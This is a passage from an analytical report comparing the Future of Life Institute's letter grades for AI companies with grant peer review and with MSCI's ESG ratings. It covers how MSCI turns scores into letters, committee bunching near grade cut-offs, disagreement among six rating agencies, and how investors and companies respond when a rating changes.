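The task also differs, because a grant reviewer has to predict whether research that nobody has done yet will matter, while most of FLI's domains concern things that companies have already done or published. FLI's reviewers also all work from the same file of evidence. We expect both facts to reduce disagreement, though perhaps not by much. Grant reviewers also read identical documents and still disagree, because they weigh the same weaknesses differently. Existential Safety is the domain most like grant review, since it concerns whether a company's plans for future systems would work.

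FLI's reviewers have one advantage in that they see the companies side by side. The Committee on Rating of Grant Applications noted that people are much better at comparing things in front of them than at comparing one thing with an abstract standard. NIH nevertheless asks for absolute ratings, because an application may compete with applications reviewed by other panels. FLI also asks for absolute grades, but a reviewer with nine companies on one sheet can hardly avoid comparing them. The order of the companies is therefore probably more reliable than the letter grades, at least where the gaps are large.

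Agreement among FLI's reviewers could also come from the companies' reputations. In Forscher's data, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, the scientist who would lead the project. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers counted past grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may reveal little about the proposal's quality. FLI's reviewers know which company they are grading, and several have followed these companies for years. If they share an impression of Anthropic as the careful one, they will agree on its grades whether or not the evidence in a particular domain supports them.

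## Letter ratings of companies in finance

Agencies have rated companies' conduct for investors since the 1980s. Their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings cover matters such as carbon emissions, workplace safety and board independence. The largest provider, the financial data company MSCI, converts a score from 0 to 10 into one of seven letter grades. Other agencies rate the same companies, and researchers can use fund holdings and share prices to see how investors respond when a grade changes. They can therefore study questions that FLI's four editions leave open.

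### From a score to a letter

MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) divides the scale into seven equal bands, each about 1.43 points wide, and groups the letters under three labels.

| Letter | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 8.571–10 | Leader |
| AA | 7.143–8.571 | Leader |
| A | 5.714–7.143 | Average |
| BBB | 4.286–5.714 | Average |
| BB | 2.857–4.286 | Average |
| B | 1.429–2.857 | Laggard |
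| CCC | 0–1.429 | Laggard |

A company that scores 7.1 gets an A and counts as average, while one that scores 7.2 gets an AA and counts as a leader. A company that scores 5.8 also gets an A, although it is 1.3 points below the first. MSCI (2026) kept the same seven letters and three labels in the definitions it published in March. It scheduled a new version of its rating model for the first half of 2026, but the changes it listed concern matters such as controversies and supply chains, not the score bands.

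MSCI's analysts follow a common scoring model instead of each choosing a letter. The model gives a company a score on two to seven environmental and social issues that matter in its industry, plus a governance score that counts for at least 33%. On a risk such as toxic waste, the score depends on the company's exposure to the risk and on how well it manages it:

7 − (exposure − management)

An exposure score below 2 counts as 2, and the result must stay between 0 and 10. A company with a management score of 5 gets a 6 if its exposure score is 6, but a 4 if its exposure score is 8.

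MSCI then compares the company's weighted average with those of its industry peers, and it stresses that the resulting letters are not absolute. If an industry's averages run from 3 to 7 and MSCI stretches this range evenly over the full scale, an average of 5.5 becomes 6.25, an A. In an industry where averages run from 2 to 6, the same 5.5 becomes 8.75, an AAA.

Applying the same method to FLI's July 2026 scores would turn Mistral's 0.33 into 0 and Anthropic's 2.66 into 10. Anthropic would then get an AAA, OpenAI and Google DeepMind an AA, Meta a BB, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a B, and the other three a CCC. Three companies would be rated "leaders", although FLI gave no company a grade above C+.

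The choice of peers also matters. Kim (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, estimates that it explains 30% of industry-level differences in ESG scores.

### Scores that stop at the line

MSCI's committees review some proposed ratings, such as those that would move a company by two or more letters, and can adjust the score. Four researchers, including Florian Berg of MIT, compared MSCI's published scores from 2014 to 2022 with the scores its written rules should have produced. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) reports that the published scores clustered just below the cut-offs for higher letters and just above those for lower ones, while the scores before committee review did not. The researchers suspect that the committees were sparing investors the cost of reshuffling their portfolios.

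MSCI (2026) rejected this, replying that the researchers had not reconstructed its method accurately, that at least 25% of its ratings change each year, and that its April 2026 scores for 9,052 companies show no systematic bunching. But those scores can't show what happened before 2023. MSCI also wrote that where such patterns had occurred, it had dealt with them through published updates, which comes close to conceding the bunching, though not the motive.

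MSCI explicitly aims to keep its ratings of governments stable, so it puts a buffer zone around each cut-off. A score that moves slightly past a cut-off need not change the letter. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would probably have kept its C+ from FLI in July 2026.

### Six raters, the same companies

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared how six agencies (MSCI, KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global and Refinitiv) rated the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Krippendorff's alpha for the six was 0.55, and researchers normally want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Credit ratings, which concern the better-defined question of whether a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99.

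When two agencies' scores have a correlation of 0.54, the agencies disagree about a given company almost as much as companies differ from each other. If each agency's scores have a standard deviation of 1 across companies, the difference between the two agencies' scores for the same company has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.54)), or 0.96. Another agency rated some of the companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average.

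To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labor practices. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category, and split the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement (56%): agencies judge the same matter by different evidence. One might judge labor practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits.
- Scope (38%): one agency includes a matter, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
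- Weights (6%): agencies consider the same matters but differ on their importance.

These shares depend partly on how broad the categories are. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all the disagreement to scope. But they got consistent results with a different set of categories, and very similar ones with 2017 data.

The small share for weights probably doesn't apply to FLI's panel, whose members use the same domains and evidence but choose their own weights. The large share for measurement is more relevant to disagreements between FLI and SaferAI, such as the one over Google DeepMind's and Meta's safety frameworks.

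Agencies also tended to view a company favorably or unfavorably in every category. Berg and colleagues found that this "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores after allowing for the company and the category. FLI's reviewers may likewise repeat their errors across domains.

### What a single letter hides

An AA from MSCI doesn't show whether the other five agencies agree. A reader who has all six ratings can see which companies the agencies disagree about and trace the disagreement to particular categories. Averaging the ratings also helps. If the agencies' differences were all random error, the reliability formula from grant review would give a reliability of 0.54 for one agency and 0.88 for the average of six.

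Some of the disagreement, though, comes from agencies defining good conduct differently rather than from error. Averaging the six agencies' ratings gives a steadier score, but not necessarily one closer to what a particular reader cares about. For a similar reason, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings, which they argue would lock in an imperfect measure. They maintain that the scores carry useful information despite the noise.

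Investors seem to care whether raters agree. Janssen and Zhang's *Do Retail Investors Care About ESG Ratings?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,025 German retail investors put more money into sustainable funds when average ratings were higher, and less when raters disagreed.

### What happens after a letter changes

*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) studies how investors and companies respond when MSCI raises or lowers a company's rating. The 2023 version covers 3,665 companies listed in the United States and 4,679 rating changes between 2013 and 2020.

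The researchers used a panel event study because highly rated companies differ from poorly rated ones in many other ways, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The study follows each company from a year before a rating change to two years after, and compares it with companies whose rating did not change at the same time. The model removes lasting differences between companies and anything that affects all companies in a given month. The remaining difference is the effect of the rating change, provided that the companies would otherwise have moved in parallel.

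Nobody can prove that assumption, but the researchers tested it in several ways. Fund holdings showed no unusual trend in the year before a rating change. When they assigned the changes to random dates, the effects disappeared. The results also held after they accounted for scandals in the press, which might have moved ratings and investors at the same time.

| Outcome | After an upgrade | After a downgrade |
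|---|---|---|
| Shares held by ESG funds, after two years | 17.1% higher | 13.1% lower |
| Largest abnormal share return | +2.62%, after 22 months | −3.78%, after 19 months |
| Capital spending, over two years | No significant change | No significant change |
| Environmental practices, over two years | No lasting change | No significant change |
| Social practices, over two years | No significant change | Lower, but already falling before |
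| Governance practices, over two years | Worse | Better |

The funds reacted slowly, which the researchers take as a sign that fund managers use the ratings to comply with their funds' rules rather than as news about a company's prospects. Those rules usually allow months to adjust.

The percentage increases in fund holdings represent small amounts of money. Before an upgrade, ESG funds owned on average 0.064% of a company's shares. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $6.4 million, and an increase of 17.1% adds about $1.1 million. Purchases this small could hardly move the share price by themselves. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* leaves open whether other investors also reacted. The price effect of upgrades is also weak, since it was significant for only three of the holding periods tested.

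The evidence on conduct is the weakest, because MSCI supplies the measures of companies' practices and also uses them in its ratings. The researchers suggest that managers try to repair a rating by improving governance, the cheapest option, and relax after an upgrade. But chance could produce a similar pattern, because a company is more likely to be downgraded when its governance score happens to be unusually low, and such scores tend to move back toward normal. The researchers caution that their results on practices may not be causal.

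### Do investors react to the letter or to the score?

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no significant difference between how ESG funds responded to letter changes that came from large score changes and how they responded to those that came from small ones. They conclude that the funds pay more attention to the letter than to the score. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure of this. For upgrades, the data are compatible with a response more than twice as large when the score change was large. ESG funds also reacted when the researchers looked at changes in scores instead of letters.

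Davani (2024), in *The Power of ESG Labels*, tested the labels more directly by comparing companies just above and just below a cut-off. Near the top of the scale, ESG investors owned more of the companies labeled "leader" than of nearly identical ones labeled "average". Near the bottom, they owned more of the "laggards". Davani attributes this to some investors buying into weak companies to improve them and profit from a later upgrade, so a bad label may attract investment as well as deter it.

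This design works only if chance decides which side of a cut-off a company falls on. If MSCI's committees were keeping companies on one side, as Berg and three other researchers argue, companies just above and below a cut-off were less comparable than the design assumes. Most of Davani's 2011–2019 data comes from years when those researchers found bunching.

According to MIT Sloan, share prices fell by an average of 2.8% in the year after a downgrade, but did not fall when a committee had apparently blocked one. The researchers think blocking the downgrades deprived investors of a warning. The letter grade itself may instead move the price, if the companies' circumstances were the same either way. But the committees may have blocked the downgrades that were least deserved.

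Some rating changes have nothing to do with a company's conduct. *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings* finds that ESG funds became more likely to pick a company after a purely mechanical increase in its rating, although funds that already owned it did not buy more. Dumitrescu (2025), in *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors*, reports that individual investors responded strongly to upgrades caused by a change of method, while institutions seemed indifferent. The findings differ on professional investors, but in both studies some investors treated a change in measurement as a change in the company. FLI's readers could make the same mistake whenever its panel or indicators change.

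### Would AI companies react in the same way?

ESG funds invest based on the ratings, and their rules can require them to sell. No comparable group of investors relies on FLI's grades. Since companies barely changed their environmental and social practices even when their share prices were at stake, it would be surprising if an FLI grade had a large effect through investors.

FLI is counting on reputational pressure instead, which the studies of MSCI's ratings don't test. More encouragingly for FLI, *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* cites work by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, who found that companies improved their environmental and social practices after bad press. FLI's grades do reach the press, though a story about a D+ may hurt a company less than one about an oil spill.

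The two grading systems also give companies different incentives. Because MSCI grades companies relative to their industry, a company can be downgraded when its competitors improve, and if the whole industry improves together, grades may not rise. FLI's absolute grades would in principle reward all nine companies for improving at once. However, a company can work out from MSCI's published model which changes would raise its score, while FLI's reviewers do not disclose their weights.

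In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia finds that companies can improve their ratings by engaging with the raters, but the improvements appear cosmetic. If AI companies behave similarly, their grades should rise first on items that take little effort, such as answering FLI's survey or publishing a policy, and last in Existential Safety.
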